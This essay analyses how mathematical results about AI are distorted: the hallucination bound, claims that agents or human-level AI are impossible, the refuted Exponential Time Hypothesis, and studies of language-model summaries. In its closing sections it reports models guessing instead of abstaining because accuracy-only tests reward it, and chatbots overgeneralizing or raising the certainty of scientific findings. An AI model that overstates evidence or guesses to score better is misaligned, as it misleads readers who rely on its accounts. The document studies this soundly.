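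Kalai and colleagues argue that δ is usually small for base models because the standard training objective rewards a model for matching the probabilities in its training text. If δ were large, the model could improve its score just by scaling some probabilities up or down, so training should remove most of the difference. They also cite OpenAI's graphs showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

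### What "20% of birthdays" means

The paper's best-known example is that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, we should expect base models to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. Suppose the data contain 100 million statements about birthdays, and 20 million of them are the only mention of a person's birthday. By Turing's method, about a fifth of future questions will then be about people the model hasn't seen. A calibrated base model will answer many of these anyway, and nearly all of its guesses will be wrong.

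The exact theorem for random facts of this kind, which holds with at least 99% probability, is

err ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the share of one-off statements and N is the number of training examples. With s = 0.2, N = 100 million and δ = 0, the guaranteed error rate is 18%. With only a million examples it falls to about 8%. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model does no worse than about 20%, so "about 20%" is a better summary than "at least 20%".

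The phrase "20% of birthday facts" is also ambiguous, because the theorem counts statements, not people. Suppose the training data mention 80 people's birthdays ten times each and another 20 people's once each. A fifth of the people appear only once, but they account for just 20 of the 820 statements, so s is 2.4%. A reader who puts the share of people into the formula would expect about eight times too many errors.

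### "Inevitable only for base models"

Kalai and colleagues anticipated this slogan in a paragraph headed "Hallucinations are inevitable only for base models". The paragraph cites *Hallucination is Inevitable* and two news articles as examples of the claim that hallucinations are inevitable. It then describes a simple model that never hallucinates, because it uses a database to answer a fixed list of questions and a calculator to do sums, and outputs "I don't know" for everything else.

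This section's heading is a little too strong, because the proof is about base models that are reasonably well calibrated. A base model that always said "I don't know" would make no errors, though it would imitate text very badly.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), the post that announced the paper, rejects the claim that "Hallucinations are inevitable", "because language models can abstain when uncertain". It also states that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some real-world questions are impossible to answer. These two statements are consistent. Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly, so a model that says "I don't know" to an impossible question loses accuracy but doesn't hallucinate.

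OpenAI's answer also has a formalization gap, because its proof counts a database with a calculator as a language model, while most readers of the post will think of ChatGPT. The example doesn't show that a chatbot could answer as many questions as ChatGPT does without ever hallucinating. To abstain at the right moments, a model has to recognise when it is likely to be wrong, and it may fail to if, for example, its training text repeats the same falsehood many times.

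### "OpenAI admits"

In *OpenAI admits AI hallucinations are mathematically inevitable, not just engineering flaws*, published in Computerworld on 18 September 2025, Swain (2025) reported that language models "will always produce hallucinations" and that better engineering can't solve the problem. The article doesn't limit this claim to base models.

Swain states the bound as "the generative error rate is at least twice the IIV misclassification rate". This omits the last two terms, including δ, the term that lets a model escape the bound by abstaining. The omission was easy to make because the short version in Kalai and colleagues' introduction also leaves out these terms, though it uses the sign ≳, meaning "at least roughly", where Swain writes "at least". The short version relies on the two terms being small, as they are for a typical base model.

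The article also quotes a passage where OpenAI concedes that GPT-5 still hallucinates and that hallucinations "remain a fundamental challenge". Swain attributes the passage to the paper, but it comes from OpenAI's post, which calls the claim in the article's headline a misconception. In the post, the sentence continues "but we are working hard to further reduce them".

The other evidence in Swain's article has similar problems. Swain presents several models' miscounts of the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" as a demonstration of the findings, but Kalai and colleagues use them to illustrate a poor model. They also report that DeepSeek's reasoning model, which spells the word out first, counts letters reliably. The article lists problems too hard for any computer, such as breaking strong encryption, among the factors that make hallucinations inevitable, but "I don't know" is a valid answer in the paper's version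 of the encryption problem.

A copy of the article that somebody posted to Hacker News in May 2026 still had the original headline, with no correction beside it.

The company had argued the opposite of what it was reported to admit. The word "admits" probably made the story more convincing, since people tend to believe a company that confesses something against its own interests.

### From the headline to a library guide

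A month later, *Hallucinations Are Inherent to AI* (McKissock, 2025), a post by a librarian at the Illinois Institute of Technology, stated that "we now know that LLM hallucinations are inevitable". It cites the paper for the finding and Computerworld for the claim that better engineering can't simply solve the problem. The Computerworld article retells the paper, and the paper contradicts it, yet the two references look like independent support. Greenberg found something similar in the literature on muscle disease, where citations made a claim look better supported than it was. The post's practical advice to check facts when using AI is sound whether or not hallucinations are inevitable.

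Other outlets quote the Computerworld article directly. Mind Matters' *AI Will Keep Hallucinating, says OpenAI* (2025) reports OpenAI as saying there is "no way" that AI will ever stop hallucinating. FlowingData, a blog about statistics and charts, quotes the article's list of factors that "made hallucinations inevitable".

The claim also spread by other routes:

- The German technology site heise put "apparently unavoidable" in its headline. heise's *OpenAI Paper* tells readers that OpenAI's post states that hallucinations can't be avoided, but ends by explaining that models can give no answer instead.
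- ScienceAlert republished an article by the mathematician Wei Xing, which states that hallucinations aren't just a side effect of current training but are "mathematically inevitable". The theorem is about a side effect of current training.
- Ukranews' *New OpenAI study shows why AI can get it wrong* credits ScienceAlert and adds that hallucinations are inevitable because AI predicts words one by one. The 2025 paper states that its analysis doesn't depend on this.
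- IMD, a Swiss business school, published an article that calls hallucination a "Gödelian inevitability", after Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which the 2025 proof doesn't use. But it keeps the exception for a system that says "I don't know", which most of the others leave out.

In the Cardiff studies of health news, exaggeration in a news story often matched exaggeration in the press release. In this case, the post closest to a press release explicitly rejected the claim, but several news sites reported it anyway. One reason may be that the post first explains that "some errors are inevitable" even with labelled data, and puts its denial near the end in a list of misconceptions, where a reader who stopped early could easily miss it.

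### The case for "inevitable"

The slogan misstates the theorem, but it could still be a fair description of the chatbots people use. The theorem proves that calibrated base models make errors, and commercial chatbots are built from those models. Later training has reduced hallucinations but not eliminated them.

In the article that ScienceAlert republished, Xing argues that a chatbot that abstained often enough to stop hallucinating would lose its users. On this view, the problem may be unfixable "as far as consumers are concerned", even though a model that never hallucinates is mathematically possible. Because this claim is about what customers will tolerate, a theorem can't settle it.

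The figures in OpenAI's post show how large the trade-off can be. They compare two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini (older) | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The newer model makes about a third as many errors, but it declines to answer more than half of the questions. Many users might find that annoying, although SimpleQA probably has a larger share of obscure questions than ordinary conversation does. The newer model still answers about a quarter of all the questions incorrectly.

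Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers grade models. Most popular tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that guesses can only gain. By accuracy alone, o4-mini beats the newer model. They propose telling the model in the question how much a wrong answer costs. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong one loses three, for example, guessing pays only when the model is more than 75% sure. (The preprint gives the penalty for that threshold as two points, which is a slip.)

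OpenAI sells access to language models, so it benefits if customers believe that hallucination is fixable and that the industry's tests are partly the cause. That is a reason to be careful with its claims about how well the fix will work. But it doesn't affect the point that a model can avoid errors by abstaining, which anyone can check with the birthday example.

### The Nature version

In April 2026, Nature published the paper by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues under a new title, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. This version proves the same bound but describes it differently.

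| | Preprint, September 2025 | Nature, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Why Language Models Hallucinate | Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations |
| Short form of the bound | error rate ≳ 2 × misclassification rate | the same |
| After further training | Hallucinations are "inevitable only for base models" | "aligned models should not hallucinate" |
| One-off facts | lead to errors by base models | "yield unavoidable errors" during pretraining |
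| Next-word prediction | the analysis doesn't rely on it | the abstract names it as a source of the problem |

Some of the changes should make the slogan harder to extract. The new title blames how people test models, and the introduction describes hallucination as a product of training and incentives "rather than an inherent LLM deficiency". Other changes could make the slogan easier to extract. The abstract now contains the phrase "unavoidable errors", and only the next sentence explains that later stages of training aim to correct them. The emphasis on next-word prediction also brings the paper closer to the explanation in Ukranews, although the theorem still covers any model that assigns probabilities to texts.

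The Nature version adds an experiment on four leading models. The researchers had each model answer every SimpleQA question twice and abstain if its two answers disagreed. For OpenAI's GPT-5, the published scores imply that wrong answers fell from about 44% to 14%, while correct answers fell from 49% to 42%. All four models lost accuracy in this way, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject the change. When the question itself stated the scoring rule, the same technique improved every model's score, including when wrong answers carried no penalty. (In that case the model chose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.)

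The experiment supports the claim about incentives, but it also shows that a simple form of abstaining is far from eliminating hallucination, because a model can give the same wrong answer twice.

Three of the paper's four authors work or have worked for OpenAI, according to its statement of competing interests. The fourth, Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech, declares none. Georgia Tech's article *The Mathematics of AI Safety* introduces the research as explaining how and why models hallucinate and what developers can do to mitigate it. That summary is brief and accurate, and it doesn't use the word "inevitable".

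The slogan has continued to appear since the new version came out. In September 2026, five months after Nature published the paper, Voss (2026) wrote in *LLM Hallucinations Proven Impossible to Fully Eliminate*, on a small AI news site, that a 2025 proof had ruled out eliminating hallucinations "under current LLM architectures". The 2025 bound depends on a model's calibration, not its architecture, and a model with the same architecture can avoid the errors by saying "I don't know".

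## Proofs that AI agents or human-level AI are out of reach

In January 2026 the news site Futurism reported that AI agents were mathematically incapable of doing functional work. An *agent* here is a language model that carries out tasks such as booking travel or writing software with little or no human help. In a 2024 press release from a Dutch university, a researcher said there would never be enough computing power to create human-level AI through machine learning. Each claim has behind it a theorem about how many steps an answer takes. The containment proof relied instead on a question that no program can answer correctly for every input.

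### A fixed amount of work per token

A language model writes one *token*, a word or part of a word, at a time. The amount of calculation needed to choose each token depends on how much text the model has to read, regardless of how hard the question is. *Hallucination Stations* (Sikka and Sikka, 2025) gives a measurement from a small Llama model, which performs exactly 109,243,372,873 operations on any 17-token prompt, whether the task is to explain renewable energy or solve an algebra puzzle.

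Sikka and Sikka estimate the work a language model does as N² × d, where N is the number of tokens in the prompt and d is how many numbers the model uses to represent each token. They reason that the model can't correctly do a task that needs more steps than that. They state in Theorem 1 that if a prompt of length N contains a task of complexity n³ or higher, where n is smaller than N, a language model or an agent built on one "will unavoidably hallucinate".

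The proof cites the *time hierarchy theorem*, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published in 1965. The theorem shows that programs with more time can solve more problems. For example, programs can solve some yes-or-no problems in about n³ steps but not in about n². The theorem's own proof uses a timed version of Contrary, the program from Turing's argument. Given another program's code, it runs that program for a limited number of steps and then gives the opposite answer. With n³ steps it can do this to every program that finishes in n² steps, so none of those programs can match it on every input.

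The time hierarchy theorem does apply to language models. If a model must answer yes or no after a single run of its calculation, there are problems it can't get right for every input. But the hierarchy theorem guarantees only that a program with too little time goes wrong on *some* inputs, while according to Theorem 1, the model fails on any prompt that contains such a task.

Sikka and Sikka accept that the model may happen to answer correctly, but they count that as a hallucination too, because the model didn't carry out the task properly. Few readers of the phrase "will unavoidably hallucinate" would guess that it covers correct answers.

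### Tasks that fit within the limit

Even on Sikka and Sikka's own estimate, many prompts don't reach the limit. Since n is smaller than N, a task of n³ steps can exceed N² × d only if N is larger than d. In the small Llama model, d is about 3,000, so the argument doesn't apply to a cubic task in a prompt of a few hundred words. With 17 tokens, n is at most 16 and n³ is at most 4,096, far less than 109 billion operations.

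One of the paper's main examples is multiplying two n×n matrices (square tables of numbers), which takes n³ multiplications by the schoolbook method. A prompt asking for the product of two 100×100 matrices has to include their 20,000 entries, so N is at least 20,000. The task needs a million multiplications, which is well within the limit of N² × d, or more than a trillion operations. Larger matrices also fit within the limit, because the prompt grows with them. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect a model to fail at this task, though the model could still get the product wrong.

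The same example treats the time one method takes as the time the task needs. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply n-by-n matrices in about n^2.807 steps, as Fortnow and Gasarch recount in *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (2026), a post on their computational complexity blog. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI brought the exponent down to 2.25. A month later, a proof showed that 2.25 is the best possible exponent for a standard class of methods, as Gasarch describes in Fortnow and Gasarch's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026).

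Sikka and Sikka also mention finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network. Their mistake is more understandable here, because most experts believed that this needed cubic time, or about n³ steps for n points. Williams (2026) refuted that belief in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP via Triangles in Sparse Lopsided Graphs* with a method that takes n^2.9995 steps, although the saving is under 1% for a network of a million points.

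Another of their examples is listing every string of k tokens from a given set, which takes exponentially many steps because the list is exponentially long. They claim that a model can't correctly answer "How many strings are there?" either. That question is easy to answer by raising the number of tokens in the set to the power k. With two tokens and strings of length ten, the answer is 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

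### Long reasoning, tools and checkers

N² × d is an estimate of the amount of computation in one run of the calculation, and a model does a run for every token it writes. Reasoning models may write thousands of tokens of intermediate steps before they answer, and each run can use the results of earlier ones, as a person doing long multiplication on paper uses the lines already written.

Sikka and Sikka discuss this objection and "intuitively" don't believe that reasoning models escape the limit, though they promise a more rigorous analysis. They first argue that each run still has the same limited complexity, and that a single step of the reasoning may need more. But a long calculation can usually be split into small steps. Computer chips do long calculations this way, even though they do a limited amount of work per clock tick.

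Their other argument is that models can't write enough tokens for many complex tasks. This is right for tasks that need exponentially many steps. They cite work by Apple researchers on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs, one disc at a time. A 20-disc puzzle takes 1,048,575 moves, and a model may well run out of room to write them all down. But this is more a limit on the length of the answer than on the model's ability, since a program of a few lines can print the moves.

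Agents can write and run such programs. Vishal Sikka accepts that this works, saying that a "pure LLM" has limitations but "you can build components around LLMs that overcome those limitations". According to the paper, several models together can also do more than one model can alone. Yet Theorem 1 explicitly covers any "LLM-based agent". A pure language model only produces text, so it needs other components even to book a flight. If the theorem doesn't cover models with components, it covers hardly any of the agents that companies sell.

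The paper's argument about checking has a similar weakness. Sikka and Sikka claim that one agent can't in general verify another's work on a task of n³ steps, because verifying would take at least n³ steps. Matrix multiplication is a counterexample. To check whether C is the product of two n × n matrices A and B, we can pick a random list r of n zeros and ones, multiply B by r, multiply A by the result, and compare the answer with C times r. This takes about 3n² multiplications. If C is wrong, the check catches it at least half the time, so 20 checks with new random lists will all miss the error less than once in a million times.

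Some answers are hard to check. Sikka and Sikka give the example of a travelling salesperson who claims to have the shortest route through 20 cities. Comparing it with every other route means going through about 10¹⁷ of them. But they explicitly rule out cleverer methods, and the best known ones take roughly 2ⁿ steps for n cities, times a modest factor. For 20 cities, 2ⁿ is about a million, so an ordinary computer can do the check quickly.

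A checker also doesn't have to be a language model. In September 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize Problem, as Willison (2026) noted in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*. Cook (2026) estimates in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* that people would have needed 132,800 hours to write the 166-page proof in checkable form. OpenAI produced a Lean proof in 17 hours. An earlier comparison found that the Lean proof doesn't follow the written one, but Lean did check it. Lean is an ordinary program, so a limit on what language models can verify doesn't apply to it.

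### From "a certain complexity" to "functional work"

Sikka and Sikka's abstract limits the claim to tasks "beyond a certain complexity", without indicating how complex that is. Their conclusion is also fairly mild, calling for "extreme care" where accuracy matters. In January 2026, Wired's *The Math on AI Agents Doesn’t Add Up* wrote that the paper "suggests" agents are "mathematically doomed to fail", dropping the condition about complexity. The article did keep the hedge "suggests" and add that the industry disagrees.

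Futurism then published Landymore's *AI Agents Are Mathematically Incapable of Doing Functional Work, Paper Finds*. The headline changed "suggests" to "finds" and "tasks beyond a certain complexity" to "functional work", which includes tasks as simple as answering an email. Landymore quotes the paper's introduction accurately in the first sentence but adds that the level of complexity is "crucially, pretty low". It is low only in the sense that n³ grows just a little faster than n², and the number of steps can still be enormous.

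Journalists were only partly responsible for the slogan. Vishal Sikka told Wired that "there is no way they can be reliable", and Futurism put the remark under its headline. The admission about added components changes the story, but it comes in the last paragraph of Landymore's article.

AI's record in 2026 is hard to reconcile with the headline. In October OpenAI released proofs that settled 372 major open problems in mathematics, though Fortnow and Gasarch's *Open No More* (2026) notes that its AI solved under 10% of the problems it attempted. Later that month Anthropic published *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), a result that one of its internal models had discovered. Agents still fail at some ordinary work. The founder of a start-up run by agents told Scientific American that the agents had a lot of trouble supervising a human intern. The time hierarchy theorem explains neither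 the successes nor the failure, since the difficulty of managing an intern doesn't come from the number of arithmetic steps involved.

### Learning to act like a person

The other theorem comes from a group led by Iris van Rooij, a cognitive scientist at Radboud University in the Netherlands. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) describes an imaginary engineer who wants to create human-like AI by learning from data. The engineer can draw examples of situations and what people do in them, and must find a program under a fixed length limit that behaves like a person.

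The required accuracy is very low. For each situation s, let B_s be the set of things a person might do, out of a set B of all possible behaviours. The program A must satisfy

Pr[A(s) is in B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

Here |B_s| and |B| are the sizes of the two sets, and |B_s|/|B| is the success rate of random guessing. The margin ε(n) can be as small as 1/nᵈ, where n is the size of the situation's description and d is any fixed number. If five of 100 possible behaviours are human-like in each situation, guessing succeeds 5% of the time. With n = 100 and d = 2, the program needs to succeed only 5.01% of the time. The engineer's method is also allowed to fail on most attempts.

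Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning. Their theorem is that it is *intractable*, meaning that no method can solve it in a number of steps that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. The low bar of 5.01% makes the theorem stronger, because if even that is out of reach, so is a convincing imitation of a person.

The proof is a *reduction*, as in the containment paper, where a perfect harm checker would have solved the halting problem. Here the hard problem is Perfect-vs-Chance. We get a supply of examples, each a string of n zeros and ones with a label of 0 or 1. We are promised that either some short, fast program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. We have to decide which is true.

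A fast method for AI-by-Learning would also give us a fast method for Perfect-vs-Chance. We run it on the examples, then test the program it finds on fresh ones. If the program labels 51% of 40,000 fresh examples correctly, that is very unlikely to be luck, so a perfect predictor must exist. If repeated attempts never beat chance, no perfect predictor exists.

The proof that Perfect-vs-Chance is hard depends on an unproven assumption. *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* (Hirahara, 2022) supplies the main step by proving that learning short programs is *NP-hard*. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, and a fast method for any NP-hard problem would give a fast method for every problem in NP. P versus NP is the open question of whether every problem in NP has a fast method. Because Hirahara's proof uses random choices,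 the theorem about AI needs a slightly stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. It assumes that even programs that use randomness can't solve every problem in NP quickly.

The abstract of *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science* mentions neither this assumption nor learning from examples. According to the abstract, the paper formally proves that "creating systems with human(-like or -level) cognition is intrinsically computationally intractable". The theorem doesn't cover writing the program by hand or copying the workings of a brain.

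### Which data the proof is about

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024), Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, points out a more serious problem. The paper he criticizes uses the letter D for two different things. In the informal description, D is the distribution of situations and human behaviour that the engineer learns from, but in the formal proof it can be any distribution that a computer can generate efficiently.

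The reduction works only for the second meaning, where D can be anything. It takes a learner built for human behaviour and feeds it the strings from Perfect-vs-Chance, which may look nothing like human behaviour. A learner could do well on human behaviour and fail on those strings. If D can be anything, the theorem shows that no fast method can learn every learnable pattern, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s. Applying this result to human behaviour changes the quantifier, turning "no method works for all data" into "no method works for human data".

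Human data have a lot of structure that learning programs can use. A record of people's chess moves, for example, reflects the rules of chess, and photographs contain edges, surfaces and objects. Guerzhoy notes that the mathematics would be the same if we replaced "human-like AI" in the proof with "recognising the pictures in ImageNet", a well-known collection of labelled photographs. Yet a neural network learned to recognise these pictures in 2012.

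Intractability is about what happens as problems grow without limit, and ImageNet's pictures have a limited size, so a defender could answer that the theorem doesn't apply to them. But the situations people deal with have a limited size too, so by the same reasoning the theorem wouldn't rule out human-like AI.

Guerzhoy considers other ways to repair the proof. Some human behaviour may be unlearnable because people can carry out complicated algorithms. For instance, someone who encrypts messages with a secret random key produces text that no program can learn to predict. But nobody would say that an AI falls short of human intelligence because it can't guess a secret key, so a repaired proof would have to find unlearnable behaviour that matters. It would also need a precise mathematical definition of "human-like", which the original lacks.

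This objection seems decisive against the claim in the abstract, but it doesn't refute the formal theorem. Guerzhoy also doesn't claim to have shown that learning human-like behaviour is feasible. Evidence on whether it is feasible has to come from studying human data and learning programs, because the theorem treats all data alike.

### "There will never be enough computing power"

Radboud University's press release described AGI (artificial general intelligence, or human-level AI) as "far from inevitable", which would be a reasonable claim even without a theorem. But the quotations in the release are much bolder. Co-author Olivia Guest says there will never be enough computing power to create AGI through machine learning, because "we'd run out of natural resources long before we'd even get close". Her claim does specify machine learning, which the abstract omits.

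The theorem doesn't support a claim about natural resources, even if we ignore Guerzhoy's objection. An intractable problem can still have a method that takes n^(log₂ log₂ n) steps. This eventually outgrows every fixed power of n, but when n is 1,000 it comes to about 9 billion steps, which a laptop can do in a few seconds. The proof doesn't estimate how large the problem is or how fast the number of steps in the best method grows, and we would need both estimates to show that we would run out of resources.

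Van Rooij gives a different reason in the release, that people effortlessly bring up something they heard fifteen minutes or half a lifetime ago. Neither memory nor conversation appears in the proof. Here the lead author substituted another reason for the proof's, whereas with the containment paper, news coverage did so when it attributed a limit that comes from the halting problem to a superintelligence's incomprehensibility.

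Computable, a Belgian trade publication, repeated both quotations in Dutch, and ScienceBlog reprinted other parts of the release in English. The claim had already spread before the press release. The web developer Bjarnason (2023), in *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science*, a blog note named after the paper, quoted the preprint's conclusion that remaking human-like minds is intractable "even under highly idealised conditions". That phrase makes the result sound stronger. The low accuracy requirement does strengthen it, but the biggest idealisation, letting the data be anything at all, makes the engineer's job harder.

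On a mailing list for humanities scholars, Thaller (2024) wrote in *AI and ML* that the paper claims to prove it "inherently impossible" to base AGI on machine learning. Thaller corrected this in the next sentence, which begins "Or not impossible" and explains that the problem is NP-hard, and so solvable in principle. This account is more accurate than the press release, but it still assumes that the theorem is about human data.

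### When an assumption turns out to be false

Many theorems about how long a problem takes to solve are *conditional*, because researchers can't yet prove the limits outright. Instead, researchers assume that one famous problem is hard and show that others must then be hard too. Until October 2026, one of the most popular assumptions was the *Exponential Time Hypothesis* (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999.

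ETH concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle with n variables that can each be true or false. Each condition in the puzzle has three parts, such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true", and the task is to decide whether some choice of values meets every condition. Trying every choice takes about 2ⁿ steps. ETH is the hypothesis that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c greater than zero. If it holds, a better method might halve the exponent or cut it by 99%, but the exponent would still grow at least in proportion to n.

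Fortnow and Gasarch's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes how OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. OpenAI's method takes roughly 2^(n·log log n/√(log n)) steps, up to a constant in the exponent. For any constant c > 0, this exponent is smaller than cn once n is large enough. Anthropic's paper on 3-SAT contains a separate refutation. Refuting the hypothesis also refutes its stronger version, the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH).

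One conditional result concerned *edit distance*, the smallest number of single-letter changes that turns one text into another. The usual method takes about n² steps for texts of length n. In 2015 researchers proved that no method can be much faster if SETH is true, and they put the condition in their title. *waves hazards and guesses* (2016), a post on another blog about theoretical computer science, quotes the title as "Edit Distance Cannot Be Computed in Strongly Subquadratic Time (unless SETH is false)".

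News stories were less careful. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi complained in 2016 that the press oversold such results, including the supposed impossibility of a faster algorithm for edit distance. In Fortnow and Gasarch's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), Fortnow replied that public interest was worth some inaccurate stories. He conceded that researchers couldn't be completely sure of assumptions like SETH, but thought they would probably not disprove such assumptions soon.

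Ten years later, the title is still true with its condition, but the claim no longer has a proof without it. The claim might still be true because, as Fortnow points out in his post on the refutation, the failure of ETH and SETH doesn't make their consequences false. Similarly, the theorem that noughts and crosses ends in a draw assumes perfect play, but two careless players can still draw.

Work by specialists who had kept the conditions also went out of date. Gasarch's new textbook on computational hardness, written with Erik Demaine and Mohammad Hajiaghayi, runs to more than 500 pages, and in Fortnow and Gasarch's post announcing it (2026), Gasarch already describes the parts that rely on two other refuted hypotheses as "a bit outdated". But the book's readers can see which results relied on which assumption, while someone who had read only "edit distance can't be improved" would have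 no way to know that news about 3-SAT affected it.

Reporting that 3-SAT is now easy would be just as wrong. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's method tries every possibility unless the puzzle has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Fortnow adds that the method gives nothing new for the travelling salesperson problem.

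The refutation also leaves P versus NP open. ETH is a stronger claim than P ≠ NP, as Chen, Rothblum and colleagues explain in *On Exponential-Time Hypotheses, Derandomization, and Circuit Lower Bounds*, so P ≠ NP could be true even if ETH is false. In Fortnow and Gasarch's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Gasarch publishes an old draft on why people believed such conjectures. They believed two of the now-refuted ones mainly because many people had looked for faster methods and failed. There is a further argument for P ≠ NP, though it isn't a proof. A fast method for 3-SAT would give a fast method for every problem in NP, which many researchers find hard to believe.

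Neither of the two papers about AI relied on ETH, so its refutation changed nothing for them:

| Claim | What it assumes | Assumption in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Some problems take n³ steps and can't be solved in n² (used by Sikka and Sikka) | nothing unproved | none needed |
| No fast method can always check that a salesperson's route is the shortest (Sikka and Sikka's example) | P ≠ NP | open |
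| No fast method can learn from every kind of data (van Rooij and colleagues) | programs that use randomness can't quickly solve every problem in NP | open |
| Edit distance can't be computed much faster than in n² steps | SETH | refuted |

A proof that P equals NP would therefore remove the support for van Rooij's theorem, but would not affect Sikka and Sikka's appeal to the time hierarchy. A proof of the assumption in the third row would make van Rooij's theorem unconditional, but would not answer Guerzhoy's objection, because the theorem would still be about arbitrary data.

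## Summaries written by language models

A chatbot's summary of a paper adds another step between the proof and the reader. The chatbot can process the whole paper in seconds, including the conditions, while few reporters have time to read it all. Researchers, mostly in medicine and general science, have begun to count how often such summaries include the conditions.

### Ten models and 4,900 summaries

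Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, collected 4,900 summaries from ten models. Of these, 4,300 summarised 200 abstracts, half from medical journals and half from journals such as Nature and Science. The other 600 summarised 100 full articles on clinical studies.

A conclusion counted as *generalized* if it contained a generic sentence, stated a result in the present tense or recommended an action. In one example, a trial found that weekly dulaglutide, at either of two doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients and left out the doses, the 26 weeks and the placebo.

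The models differed greatly. These are the counts for the 100 medical abstracts:

| Text | Generalized conclusions, plain request | Generalized conclusions, model told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20 | |
| Claude 2 | 19 | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | not tested |
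| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| Llama 2 70B | 51 | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Peters and Chin-Yee found that asking for accuracy led to worse summaries from every model they tried it on except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They compare this to trying not to think of a pink elephant, but they haven't tested that explanation. They also tried only one wording, "do not introduce any inaccuracies", so their result doesn't show that requests for accuracy backfire in general.

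The paper reports observing no tendency to overgeneralize in Claude's summaries. The difference between those summaries and the abstracts was not statistically significant, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet's summaries contained twice as many generalized conclusions as the abstracts.

Some of the changes they counted may also be harmless. Changing "was associated with" to "is associated with" counts as generalizing a conclusion, but readers in Clelland and Haigh's study drew the same inferences from both tenses.

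### "Nearly five times more likely"

Peters and Chin-Yee compared the 600 article summaries with summaries in NEJM Journal Watch, where medical experts write for other doctors. The comparison produced the study's best-known figure, an odds ratio of 4.85 (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). The human summaries did not differ significantly from the articles themselves.

Their abstract describes this result as "nearly five times more likely", which is wrong because odds aren't probabilities. Odds are the number of cases with a feature divided by the number without it. Llama 3.3's summaries of medical abstracts had odds of 89 to 11, and the abstracts themselves had odds of 20 to 80. The first odds are about 32 times the second, but 89% is less than five times 20%. Similarly, if 30% of the human summaries had generalized conclusions, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that about 68% of the machine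 summaries did, a little over twice the share.

The figure also combines results from different models. The comparison covered only GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, and GPT-4 Turbo wrote four of the six sets of summaries. The odds ratio relative to the human summaries was about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo used through its API and about 29 for DeepSeek.

Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* widened the claim further. It reported that versions of ChatGPT, Llama and DeepSeek were five times more likely than human experts to oversimplify findings "in an analysis of 4,900 summaries". The comparison with humans excluded Llama and covered only 600 of the summaries. People made these overgeneralizations, and there is no sign that a chatbot contributed.

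### Models from 2026

All ten of those models are now old. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones on a related problem: whether a rewrite keeps the certainty of the original. The models paraphrased single sentences from research papers and radiology reports, or rewrote the research findings as news. Another model, GPT-5.4 mini, then judged which version sounded more certain.

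Most models raised the certainty of scientific findings more often than they lowered it, up to twice as often. Larger models did better in some families. In news rewrites, Claude Haiku 4.5 raised the certainty in 50% of cases and the larger Claude Opus 4.7 in 32%. GPT-5.4 raised it in 15% and lowered it in about 31%, so not all language models tend to overstate findings. By the same judge's ratings, human journalists' versions of these findings changed the certainty in 24% of cases, less often than any model's, though the journalists were doing a different task.

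The judge matched the average of the human ratings better than a typical rater did, but this is an easy standard to meet, because people disagree a lot about how certain a sentence sounds.

In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) studied longer reports, which an agent writes by searching the web and citing what it finds. They extracted each report's main conclusions, then had one model search the cited documents for support and another search them for counter-evidence and limits. A judge then scored each conclusion from 1 (faithful) to 5, where 3 or more means the conclusion materially overstates the evidence.

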